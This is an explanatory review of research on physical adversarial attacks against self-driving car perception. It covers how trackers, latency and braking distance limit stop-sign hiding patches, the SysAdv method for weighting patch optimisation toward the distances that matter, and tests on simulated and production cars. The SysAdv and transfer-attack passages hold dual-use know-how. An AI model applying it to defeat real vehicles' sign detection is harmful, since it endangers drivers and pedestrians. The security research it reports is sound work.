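# How timing and geometry limit attacks on self-driving vehicles

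## How a driving system sees, remembers and reacts

Self-driving vehicles sense the road chiefly with cameras and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses), and software uses the sensor data to steer and brake. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives the usual scale of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and step in when needed. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take back control on request. At Level 4, the vehicle drives itself within set conditions, and nobody on board has to take over.

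These vehicles rely on neural networks for much of their object detection, and an attacker can cause a neural network to make errors by making small, carefully chosen changes to its input. Researchers have done this with stickers, projected images, lasers and lamps. A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that isn't there. Papers on LiDAR usually call these "removal" and "injection" attacks. Most attack papers report the per-frame success rate, which is the share of camera images or LiDAR scans in which the attack fools the detector.

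However, a vehicle does not act on single frames. After a wrong detection, several other pieces of software process the result, and the car travels some distance over a fraction of a second before it can make a wrong manoeuvre. The software, the distance or the delay can each undo the attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced a stop-sign attack that fooled its detector in 71% of frames but never made the simulated car cross the stop line.

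### From sensor frame to brake

The driving stack is the chain of software that connects the sensors to the steering and brakes. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes the common modular design. One detector draws labelled boxes around objects in the camera image, such as cars, pedestrians and stop signs. Another fits three-dimensional boxes around groups of points in the LiDAR scan. Fusion combines the results from the different sensors. Meanwhile, a localisation module works out where the vehicle is, usually from satellite navigation or by comparing the surroundings with a detailed map.

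A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into objects, each with a position and a velocity, and a prediction module estimates how they will move over the next few seconds. The planner uses this information to choose a path and a speed, and the controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Real driving stacks use sensor data differently, and the differences matter to an attacker. Much of the research uses Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and the open-source Autoware. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) examined both and found that Apollo's fusion waits for a LiDAR scan before it adds data from cameras and radar, while the Autoware version studied detected obstacles by LiDAR alone. A sticker that hides a parked car from the camera would therefore not change that version's list of obstacles.

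### Where the time goes

Sensors sample the road at intervals. In nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, the LiDAR scans 20 times a second and the cameras take 12 images a second. Other vehicles carry slower LiDARs and much faster cameras. Each frame also takes time to capture, because a LiDAR sweeps its beams around and many cameras read out each image row by row. An attack that must follow this internal timing is called a synchronised attack.

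Processing takes longer than sampling. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines end-to-end latency as the cumulative delay from sensor input to actuator output. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) measured most of this delay on a full-size vehicle running Autoware. The mean time from sensor data to driving decision was 522 ms, with 91 ms for preprocessing, 31 ms for localisation, 281 ms for perception and 119 ms for planning. About 369 ms of the total was spent passing messages between modules rather than computing. The measurement excludes the time the sensor needs to capture a frame and the time the brakes need to act, so the full delay is longer.

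A driving system can spend half a second on each frame and still handle ten frames a second because its modules work on successive frames at the same time, like stations on an assembly line. A module that falls behind has to skip frames. Pham and colleagues explain that a system running at 10 Hz drops any frame whose processing takes more than 100 ms. They also found that detection slows as the number of detected objects rises.

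The delay therefore varies from moment to moment. He and Shi measured delays from 320 ms to 1,418 ms, with one frame in a hundred taking longer than 1,037 ms. These figures come from one vehicle and one software release, and a production car with dedicated hardware may be faster. But nobody can yet guarantee a maximum delay for this kind of stack. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a review of timing research on Autoware, concludes that no combination of existing methods fully guarantees the safety of the whole system.

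### What the tracker keeps from earlier frames

Detectors make mistakes even without an attack. They miss a car for a frame or two, or mistake a shadow for one. A vehicle that braked and released at each such error would be undrivable, so the tracker smooths out these errors. It is also the main place where the stack stores information from earlier frames.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard tracking method. For each object, the tracker runs a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. When a new frame arrives, the filter predicts where the object should now be. The tracker then matches predicted boxes to detected ones, usually by how much they overlap, and the filter corrects its estimate using the matched detection. If no detection matches, the tracker uses the prediction instead, so the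 planner continues to receive an object that the detector no longer detects.

Two thresholds govern this memory. The tracker starts to follow a new object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames (the creation threshold) and drops it after R consecutive frames without a match (the deletion threshold). Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set H to the number of frames in 0.2 seconds and R to the number in two seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Deployed software can drop objects much sooner. Wang and colleagues tested three pairs of values, two from driving stacks and one from the research literature. At 20 frames a second and 60 km/h, they correspond to the following distances.

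| Source of the setting | H | R | Road covered in H frames | Road covered in R frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 3.3 m | 5.0 m |
| Autoware.AI, an older Autoware | 3 | 5 | 2.5 m | 4.2 m |
| Research literature | 4 | 40 | 3.3 m | 33 m |

If each frame is an independent draw, a larger R lowers an attack's chance of success. An attack that succeeds in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of hiding an object in six given frames in a row (0.9⁶), and a 0.2% chance over 60 frames. At a 98% success rate, the chance over 60 frames is still only 30%. For R = 60, Jia and colleagues accordingly put the success rate needed to erase a tracked object above 98%. They knew of no attack on detectors that had reached that rate.

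Neighbouring frames in real driving look much alike, so an attack's results on them are not independent. The attack tends to work almost always at some distances and almost never at others. An average over the whole approach leaves out this pattern, so the same 70% success rate can be harmless or dangerous depending on where the successes fall.

The thresholds also affect each type of attack differently. An attacker who hides an object from the moment it comes into view only has to prevent H detections in a row, so with H = 4, one miss in every four frames would be enough. Once the tracker has the object, the attacker needs R consecutive misses. An attacker who makes a false object appear needs H consecutive false detections to create it, and the tracker may then keep it for up to R more frames without further effort from the attacker.

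### Size in the image and distance on the road

Geometry enters through the camera. In the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point, the object and its image form similar triangles, so that s/f = L/D, or

s = Lf/D,

where L is the real width of the object, D its distance, f the focal length in pixels and s its width in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide covers about 19 pixels at 40 m, 38 at 20 m and 75 at 10 m. Any pattern that an attacker puts on the sign shrinks with it. At 40 m the detector has 19 pixels across the whole sign, and fine detail in a sticker is gone.

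The relation also gives how long the camera sees the sign at each size. Wang and colleagues derive that, at constant speed v and frame rate η, the number of frames per pixel of width is ηLf/(vs²). The count falls with the square of the size, so the sign is small in most of the frames that show it. At 60 km/h and 20 frames a second, the camera takes 24 frames while the sign grows from 19 to 38 pixels, 12 while it grows from 38 to 75, and 6 while it doubles once more.

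Whether it sees the sign in time depends on the brakes. A car that slows from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops after v/a seconds, during which its average speed is v/2, so its braking distance is

v²/2a.

If the system takes time t to react, a car moving at speed v travels an extra distance vt before the brakes act. Doubling the speed doubles this reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance.

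A car travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, moves 0.83 m between images if its camera delivers 20 frames a second, and 1.67 m during each rotation of a LiDAR that rotates ten times a second. Hard braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in about 20 m, and each half second of delay adds 8.3 m. He and Shi's mean latency adds 8.7 m, so for the car to stop at the sign, the image that triggers braking must be taken at least about 28.5 m away, where the sign is 26 pixels wide. If the stack has to build a new track first, with H = 4, the first of the four detections must come at least 31 m from the sign.

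Suppose the detector normally picks up the sign at 40 m. The camera takes about 14 images in the 0.7 seconds between 40 m and 28.5 m, and a hiding attack must keep the sign out of the tracker throughout. Hiding the sign closer than that can only change how far the car overruns the line. If the detector finds the sign earlier and the tracker already holds it, the attack must also start earlier. With R = 6, the misses must begin 5 m before the critical point, and with R = 40, they must begin about 62 m from the sign, where it is 12 pixels wide.

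Wang and colleagues define the system-critical range as the distances that can still affect the outcome. It runs from the minimum braking distance out to the point where the detector, without an attack, begins to find the object. Latency and gentler braking both push the near end outwards. At 3.4 m/s², the milder of the two braking rates in their tests, a car needs 41 m to stop from 60 km/h even if it reacts at once.

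Hiding attacks are harder against a slow car than a fast one. At 30 km/h the same car travels 4.4 m during the system's latency and brakes in another 5 m, so it can still stop for a sign that it first notices about 9 m away. The attack would have to keep the sign hidden from 40 m down to 9 m, over about 74 images, while the sign grows to 80 pixels and becomes steadily easier to detect.

### When a wrong detection changes the drive

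An error in one module, such as a missed sign, is a component error. A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle does or tells its driver, such as running the stop line, braking for nothing or leaving its lane. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2022), an earlier survey of AI security in driving, treats the step from component error to system-level effect as one of the field's main gaps. It gives two examples of component errors that have no system-level effect: the detector misses an object too far away for emergency braking to matter, or tracking compensates for the miss.

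Zhang and colleagues turn such cases into explicit conditions. They class an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames as intermittent at best. An attack's error must dominate when fusion combines it with data from other sensors, and it can lead to a collision or hard braking only if it concerns something close to a moving vehicle. Later modules can filter errors, but they can also make them worse. Tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one, and prediction can extend the motion of a false object at middle distance into a conflict just ahead. The conditions are the judgement of experts who reviewed the literature by hand, and the 90% threshold is a convention, not a measured value.

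The same distinction applies to testing. In an open-loop test, researchers feed recorded sensor data to the software and compare its output with a reference, so the software's decisions don't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reaction changes what its sensors detect next. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving networks in simulation, regards open-loop evaluation as insufficient for this reason. A steering error of a few degrees may look trivial when tested on a recording, but on the road it moves the camera, so the next image is taken from a worse position.

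Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied 72 kinds of artificial noise, blur, weather and sensor faults to camera and LiDAR data, first on recordings and then live on a Volkswagen Passat driving down a public street at 20 km/h. None of these disturbances was designed as an attack, but the study is the best evidence of how far offline and on-road tests diverge, because its offline results predicted failure on the road poorly. A blur like that of frosted glass barely changed the steering output on recordings but made the car oversteer out of its path. Raindrops caused more than three times the average error offline, yet the car finished the route even at the highest severity. In the LiDAR tests, the car completed the route when random thinning of the scan removed a quarter of the detections, but failed at every severity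 of impulse noise, which left 96% of them in place.

In that last kind of case, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish and reappear over consecutive frames, although in runs that the car completed, parked vehicles near it stayed detected in at least 94% of cases on average. They suspect that brief misses can be enough to cause a collision, and that repeated flicker keeps the planner from settling on a path. If they are right, the fact that one stack's memory protects it from short gaps doesn't mean another's will. The study has only 119 on-vehicle runs across all its disturbances and severities, so the result for any single pairing may be partly due to chance. The weak link between offline and road results is a more reliable finding.

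Some newer systems have no separate tracker. The camera model in the same study was an end-to-end design, a single network that maps images directly to steering. Zhang and colleagues leave such designs out of their survey. H and R do not apply to these systems, although the pinhole relation and the braking distance still do. *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines attacks on vision-language-action models, which produce written reasoning along with a trajectory, and reports that open-loop error did not capture the attacks' effects on safety. In closed loop, an attack sometimes masked one kind of failure while causing another.

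### Where, when and for how long

A threat model states what the attacker knows, can do and wants, and under which conditions. Yan and Yin classify the attacker's knowledge in the usual way. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the details of the neural network, while in a black-box attack, the attacker has only its outputs or a substitute model to practise on. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) gives a fuller threat model, with separate entries for capabilities, objectives, constraints and environment. Its attacker has already broken into the car's software, and the cars are small research models that move at 1 to 2 m/s. At 30 images a second, they advance 3 to 7 cm per image, compared with more than half a metre for a car at 60 km/h. Results from the small cars can show that an attack disturbs the steering, but they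 give little indication of whether it could be carried out in the time available on a road vehicle.

An attacker outside the vehicle faces physical limits on where the attack can come from, when it takes effect and how long the effect lasts. A sticker, lamp or laser has to reach the sensor from a place where a person can stand or leave an object, and the angle changes as the car passes. The effect must fall inside the system-critical range, and a synchronised attack must also match the sensor's scan or exposure to within a small fraction of a frame. H and R determine how long the effect must last. An attack can easily meet two of these demands and fail on the third. For example, a roadside laser may have a clear line to the sensor and perfect timing for one scan, but lose its aim as the car covers the next five metres.

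The time available to an attacker also depends on whether a human driver can intervene. With driver assistance, an attentive driver can brake for a stop sign that the software missed or override a steering error, so the attack must cause harm before the driver notices and acts. At 60 km/h, the car travels 16.7 m for each second the driver takes to react, and a driver who has come to trust the system may take several seconds. A driverless vehicle must rely on its own sensors, maps and fallback routines to catch the error. If an appearing attack makes it stop for an obstacle that does not exist, there is no driver to see that the road is clear and drive on.

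## Hiding a stop sign from an approaching car

In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues published *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They had photographed altered images from different distances and angles, and a neural network classified most of the photographs correctly. They argued that a printed pattern works only over a narrow range of sizes, so a car driving towards an altered stop sign would misread it only briefly.

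Anish Athalye and colleagues addressed this problem in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, draws random sizes, angles and lighting at each step and adjusts the pattern to fool the network on average across them. The main change as a car approaches a sign is in distance, however, and Lu, Sibai and Fabry acknowledged in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that such objects fool networks from different angles but at a roughly fixed distance.

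The dispute was also about which kind of network the attack had to fool. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had altered real stop signs so that a network misread them, but they cropped each image to the sign before giving it to the network. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu's group tested the same signs on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both still found them. A detector has to find the sign in the full image, and the box it draws around the sign is imprecise. To fool a detector, a pattern would therefore have to work despite changes in size, viewing angle, lighting and box position, and the group saw no evidence that such patterns existed.

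In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made posters and stickers that caused a detector to ignore a stop sign at varying distances and perspectives. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues fooled the detector Faster R-CNN with patterns that people would probably notice but not be fooled by.

Printed patterns could fool a detector from more than one distance, but not necessarily from the distances at which a car has to start braking. Eykholt and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded about 63.5% of the time between 0 and 30 feet (9 m) from the sign. A car travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) needs about 10 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so at that speed the whole test range was too close to the sign to affect whether the car could stop.

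### Five printed signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks make a car run a stop sign. For each of four detectors (three versions of YOLO, and Faster R-CNN), they chose the most effective published attack. They could not get source code for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt two, RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues and FTE by Wei Jia and colleagues (*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). For the third, SIB, they printed images supplied by its creators, Yue Zhao and colleagues. The rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames over the original 30 feet, close to the published rate.

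Wang and colleagues put full-size printed signs at the roadside and filmed them with a phone along the direction of travel, from 45 m away down to 4 m. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign to vary the angle. Wang's team divided the stretch into nine ranges, most of them 5 m long, and calculated how often the detector found the sign in each, using at least 400 video frames per range.

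They then fed these rates into a driving simulator, which has the sign's exact position and can produce a perfect detection in every frame. The researchers randomly deleted detections to match the filmed rates, so if a patch had hidden the sign in 60% of the frames in some range, they deleted each detection there with a probability of 60%. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers for speed and steering. The car approached each sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), which are common speeds on American roads with stop signs, and made ten runs at each speed from random starting positions.

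Averaged over the nine ranges, RP2 hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 71.2% of frames. SIB and FTE each reached about 53% on YOLOv3, and FTE reached 41% on YOLOv5. SIB reached only 5% on Faster R-CNN, perhaps because the patch came from a differently trained copy of that detector. The car never crossed the stop line in 150 runs.

### Where the misses fell

The detection rates from the footage explain most of this result. The table shows how often YOLOv5 found the sign at each distance. The last column is for SysAdv, the improved attack that Wang and colleagues later developed.

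| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign | FTE patch | FTE patch with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 99% | 88% | 7% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 53% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–5 m | 100% | 91% | 84% |

At 6 m/s², the car needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. The original FTE patch worked well at distances over 30 m, but YOLOv5 found the sign in 88% of frames between 25 and 20 m. At 35 mph the camera takes about six frames over those five metres, which is usually enough to start tracking the sign. At lower speeds the car can start braking closer to the sign, where the detector finds it almost every time.

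The 71% figure for RP2 is even less informative because it is an unweighted average over all nine ranges, including those beyond 20 m, where YOLOv2 could not detect even the unaltered sign. An unaltered sign would score about 66% by the same calculation. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The patch reduced detection only in the last 10 m, where a car at 25 mph can no longer stop in time.

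### How many frames show the sign at each size

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the way earlier researchers had used Expectation over Transformation. The method looks for the patch p that minimises

E[ℒ(p, s)], with the width s drawn from a distribution S,

where ℒ is low when the detector misses a sign s pixels wide. Earlier attacks drew s uniformly from some range, so that every size counted equally. An approaching car does not see every size equally often.

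Suppose the car starts at a distance D₀ from the sign and drives at a constant speed v, while the camera takes η frames a second. After F frames the car has covered vF/η, so the remaining distance is D = D₀ − vF/η. In the pinhole model, D = Lf/s, where L is the sign's real width and f the focal length. Setting the two equal gives

F = (η/v)(D₀ − Lf/s),

which is the number of frames taken by the time the sign has grown to s pixels. Its derivative is the number of frames per pixel of width:

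dF/ds = ηLf/(vs²).

To turn this into a probability for each size, one divides by the sum over all sizes, and η, L, f and v cancel:

p(sᵢ) = (1/sᵢ²) / Σₖ(1/sₖ²).

The distribution is therefore the same for every constant speed and every camera, and the attacker needs to know only the sign's smallest and largest sizes in the image. Sign sizes in 30 simulated approaches followed this distribution. If the sign grows from 30 to 416 pixels, it is under 100 pixels wide in about 75% of the frames, but uniform sampling would put only 18% of samples in that range.

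The two ends of the system-critical range set these sizes. Wang and colleagues converted the distances to pixels with the camera data in nuScenes.

Narrowing the range matters because one patch can't be optimised equally well for every size. In a purely simulated test, an RP2 patch optimised for widths of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 81% of frames between 15 and 20 m, and in 68% between 10 and 15 m. A patch optimised for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 1% and 0% of frames at those distances. The second patch did better only between 4 and 5 m, where the car is already too close to stop. There it hid the sign in 99% of frames, against 7% for the first.

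### What SysAdv changed

SysAdv combines the 1/s² distribution with the system-critical range, and an attacker can add it to existing patch methods. Wang and colleagues printed new signs, filmed them and repeated the simulation. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New size distribution only | Critical range only | Both (SysAdv) |
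|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, compared with 20 to 28 points for either change alone. The overall per-frame success rate rose much less, for example from 41% to 62% on YOLOv5, because most of the improvement came at the distances that matter for the violation rate.

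The attack was weakest at 25 mph. A car at that speed can wait to brake until the sign is about 10 m away, and YOLOv5 found the patched sign in 96% of frames between 15 and 10 m. The table's 10% comes from a patch optimised with an extra penalty on abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. That patch hid the sign in 42% of frames between 15 and 10 m, but in only 24% between 25 and 20 m, compared with 93% without the penalty.

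Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker settings and braking rate, using FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. They tested three settings for H and R, the numbers of consecutive frames needed to start and drop a track. With braking at 6 m/s², the original patch caused no violations under any setting, while SysAdv caused them in 90% to 100% of runs. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², SysAdv caused violations in every run, and the original patch caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, 50% with Autoware's and 40% with the research setting of R = 40.

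The claim that older attacks have no effect on driving therefore holds only if the car brakes hard. The results for gentle braking are also hard to reconcile with the filmed detection rates. A car limited to 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and the original patch hid the sign in every frame beyond 35 m. Yet at least half of the runs ended in a legal stop, so the simulated car may have braked harder than the set limit.

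The older attacks did better against pedestrian detection. Wang and colleagues digitally added a T-shirt pattern from earlier research to videos of pedestrians. The pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs across three versions of YOLO and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. On YOLOv5, the original pattern caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 60% of runs at 35 mph. The older attacks' complete failure against stop signs therefore does not generalize to all adversarial patterns.

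### Thirty-two frames at 35 mph

At 35 mph, the car covers the 25 m between 45 m and its braking point at 20 m in 1.6 seconds, during which a camera running at 20 frames a second takes 32 frames. A tracker with R = 40 drops a sign only after 40 consecutive misses, so if it is already tracking the sign at 45 m, no patch can erase the track before the car has to brake. The patch has to prevent the track from forming.

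Suppose a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, and frames are independent. The chance of 40 misses in a row is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, and the chance of five in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The same patch would almost always stop a new track from forming. With H = 4, the detector has to find the sign in four consecutive frames. This happens within the 32 frames in only about 0.3% of approaches if the detection rate is 10%, and in about two thirds of approaches if the rate is 50%.

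The tracker's long memory did not protect the car from SysAdv because YOLOv5 almost never found the patched sign beyond 25 m, so the tracker usually had no track to keep.

### Random misses, ten runs and a phone camera

The simulation deleted detections independently from frame to frame, which mixes hits and misses evenly, but on a real approach misses tend to come in runs. This can change the outcome in either direction. Suppose the detector misses a sign in 16 of the 32 frames. If the misses all come first, the tracker starts a track three or four frames after they end, still 9 to 10 m before the braking point, and the car stops. If they all come last, a tracker with R = 5 drops the sign, and a car that has not yet begun to slow may drive on.

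Ten runs per setting is also a small number. No violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, and the 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph is a single run. The smaller differences could therefore be due to chance, though the large ones, such as from 0% to 100%, are far too big for that.

The baselines are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues say that they compared SysAdv with the original attacks only in settings where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. This excluded YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, but their first set of results lists no violations for the unaltered sign at any speed. The exclusion is more plausible, because YOLOv2 did not detect the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, and a car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop. The first set's finding of no violations is therefore better supported for the newer detectors than for the pair with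 the 71% success rate.

The researchers also inserted the detections directly, which left out the time a real detector takes to compute them. With the mean latency of 522 ms that He and Shi measured on a full-size vehicle, a car at 35 mph would travel another 8 m before braking and would need the sign in its tracker at about 28 m. The original FTE patch already hid the sign from YOLOv5 in half of the frames at that distance. The older attack might therefore work on a slower driving stack, although such a stack would sometimes react too late to an unaltered sign as well.

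Wang and colleagues filmed the signs with a phone in sunshine and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They say the effect on a real vehicle remains unclear. Their project page lists the code as "coming soon", so other groups have had to rebuild the attack.

### Tests since 2023

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SysAdv to test a defence. They printed a patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in all frames between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% within 4 m. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' patches had worked at long range and failed close up. Wu and colleagues suggest that their own patch failed at long range because the camera could not resolve the pattern. At 40 km/h, their patch would start to work only about 2 m before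 the point where a car has to brake hard, and by then the car would probably be tracking the sign.

Wu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop simulation with the patch drawn into the scene, so that errors came from the detector processing each image rather than from random deletions. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for an unaltered sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, but with the patch, missed stops increased quickly with speed. Matching the patch's brightness to its surroundings weakens the attack. At 40 km/h, the car still missed more than half of its stops when the brightness was moved 60% of the way towards that of the surroundings, and more than 10% when it matched fully.

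This supports Wang and colleagues' main finding that SysAdv can make a simulated car miss a stop sign, and does so more often at higher speed. But a car following this rule fails to stop only if the detector almost never finds the sign during the whole approach. The simulated patch therefore probably worked from farther away than the printed one. Wu and colleagues also tested the patch on footage from another organisation's vehicle, recorded at 20 km/h. The patch hid the sign in 72% to 76% of frames, but the test did not measure whether a car would have stopped.

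One version of the AdROD defence uses the tracker to recognise the attack. If a tracked sign vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system runs up to ten randomly varied copies of the detector to look for it. In the simulation, this prevented all missed stops at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car still occasionally missed a stop because there were too few frames to start a track, so the system could not detect that the sign had vanished. A version that runs all ten copies on every frame prevented all missed stops, but ran at only 5.4 frames a second on the embedded computer that Wu and colleagues tested.

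Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, directly measured how long a sign must stay hidden. Their small model car braked after accumulating enough detections of a stop sign. Once the car had a stable detection, they overlaid a patch on the sign for a set time and counted the attack as successful if the car braked late. The attack succeeded in 50% of cases when the patch lasted half a second (7 to 8 lost frames), 90% at one second (15 to 16 frames), and 100% at three seconds (48 to 58 frames). The frame counts apply only to this car and its braking rule, but they come from a moving vehicle that reacted to what it detected.

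Tsai and colleagues also varied how much of the sign the patch covered. When it covered 30% or 60%, the detector still found the sign occasionally, which was enough to make the car brake every time. The attack worked reliably only when the patch covered at least 90% of the sign, and an attacker who can do that could simply cover the whole sign.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised this objection years earlier. Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it over takes less effort and expertise than designing a patch, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a strong objection to patches that cover most of a sign, but a weaker one to patches that leave it readable, because other drivers still stop and nobody has an obvious reason to report the sign.

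The older attacks succeeded in at least one later test. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car with automatic braking approached stop signs altered by several of the older methods, braked late and passed them. But the detection rate for the unaltered sign was only 75%, so even a small drop may have been enough to delay braking. Like the results for gentle braking, this suggests that older patches can work against a system that has little distance to spare.

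Distance also matters for appearing attacks, which show the car a false stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared how often a simulated car stopped under several such attacks, and attributed the differences mainly to the range over which each fake sign fooled the detector. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a single simulated pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt made the driving model report stop signs, but the car never stopped.

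Many attack papers still do not measure what the car does. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator, but used the simulator only to produce images for the detector. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) filmed a pedestrian with a printed patch from a car moving at about 7 km/h, and the detector missed the person completely. At that speed, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 30 cm, and half a second of latency adds another metre. To cause a collision, the patch would have to keep hiding the pedestrian until the car was little more than a metre away.

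None of these studies tested a patched stop sign on a full-size car that was braking automatically. Such a car may also keep a detected sign in memory for longer than any tracker setting in the simulations. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a hiding attack has to succeed along the entire approach if the car uses spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.

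## Altered traffic signs tested on production cars

Many cars on sale today read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show them on the dashboard. In the United States, at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands of 2023 offered this traffic sign recognition. Manufacturers keep the software secret, so an attacker cannot optimise a pattern against the car's own detector. The attacker has to design it on a public detector, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the one in the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

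*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* lists six earlier papers that fooled detectors with printed patches or posters. Only two had tested a commercial car, each using one car model and one attempt per attack. The new study, which appeared at a security conference in 2025, tested three published hiding attacks on four cars. Ningfei Wang, who had also led the work on SysAdv, led the study.

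### Four cars on a parking roof

The team borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, it names five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but does not say which four it tested, calling them C1 to C4. C1 displays only stop signs, C2 displays both stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 display only speed limits.

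According to the team, the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of five brands, so it includes one brand the team did not test and all the untested models from the other four. If the untested brand is Toyota, the other four account for only about 19%.

The attacks were RP2, SIB and FTE, the three used in the SysAdv study. No other hiding attacks had transferred between detectors in the physical world. The team rebuilt all three and designed each attack's pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign. Five pairings of car and sign, with six patterns each, made 30 combinations.

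The team drove each combination three times across the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars started about 50 m from the sign and moved at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit on the roof. Production cars do not show what their detector finds in each frame, so the team scored whole drives. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit at the moment of passing. All the cars that read speed limits display a new limit only once halfway past the sign, where the limit starts to apply.

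Every car displayed the unaltered signs on every drive. Of the 30 combinations, only RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5 worked, both against the stop sign in C2 and on all three drives. The other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, or 51.6% on average. FTE fooled none of these four cars, although it had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper.

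The two averages measure different things, however. The original papers mostly counted frames on academic detectors, and the new study counted combinations of pattern, sign and car. The overall rate also depends on the mix of signs, since the attacks worked in two of 12 combinations with stop signs and in none of 18 with speed limit signs.

Three drives per combination is a very small sample. No successes in three drives is compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The team argues that a combination with no variation in its results needs no significance test, but a fourth drive could still have gone differently. Its better argument is that each drive gives the detector many chances to find the sign, and still no combination produced a mixed result. A larger test would also have been hard to run outdoors. Three drives for each of 14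 signs took more than two hours per car, and 30 drives for each would have taken at least ten, in changing light.

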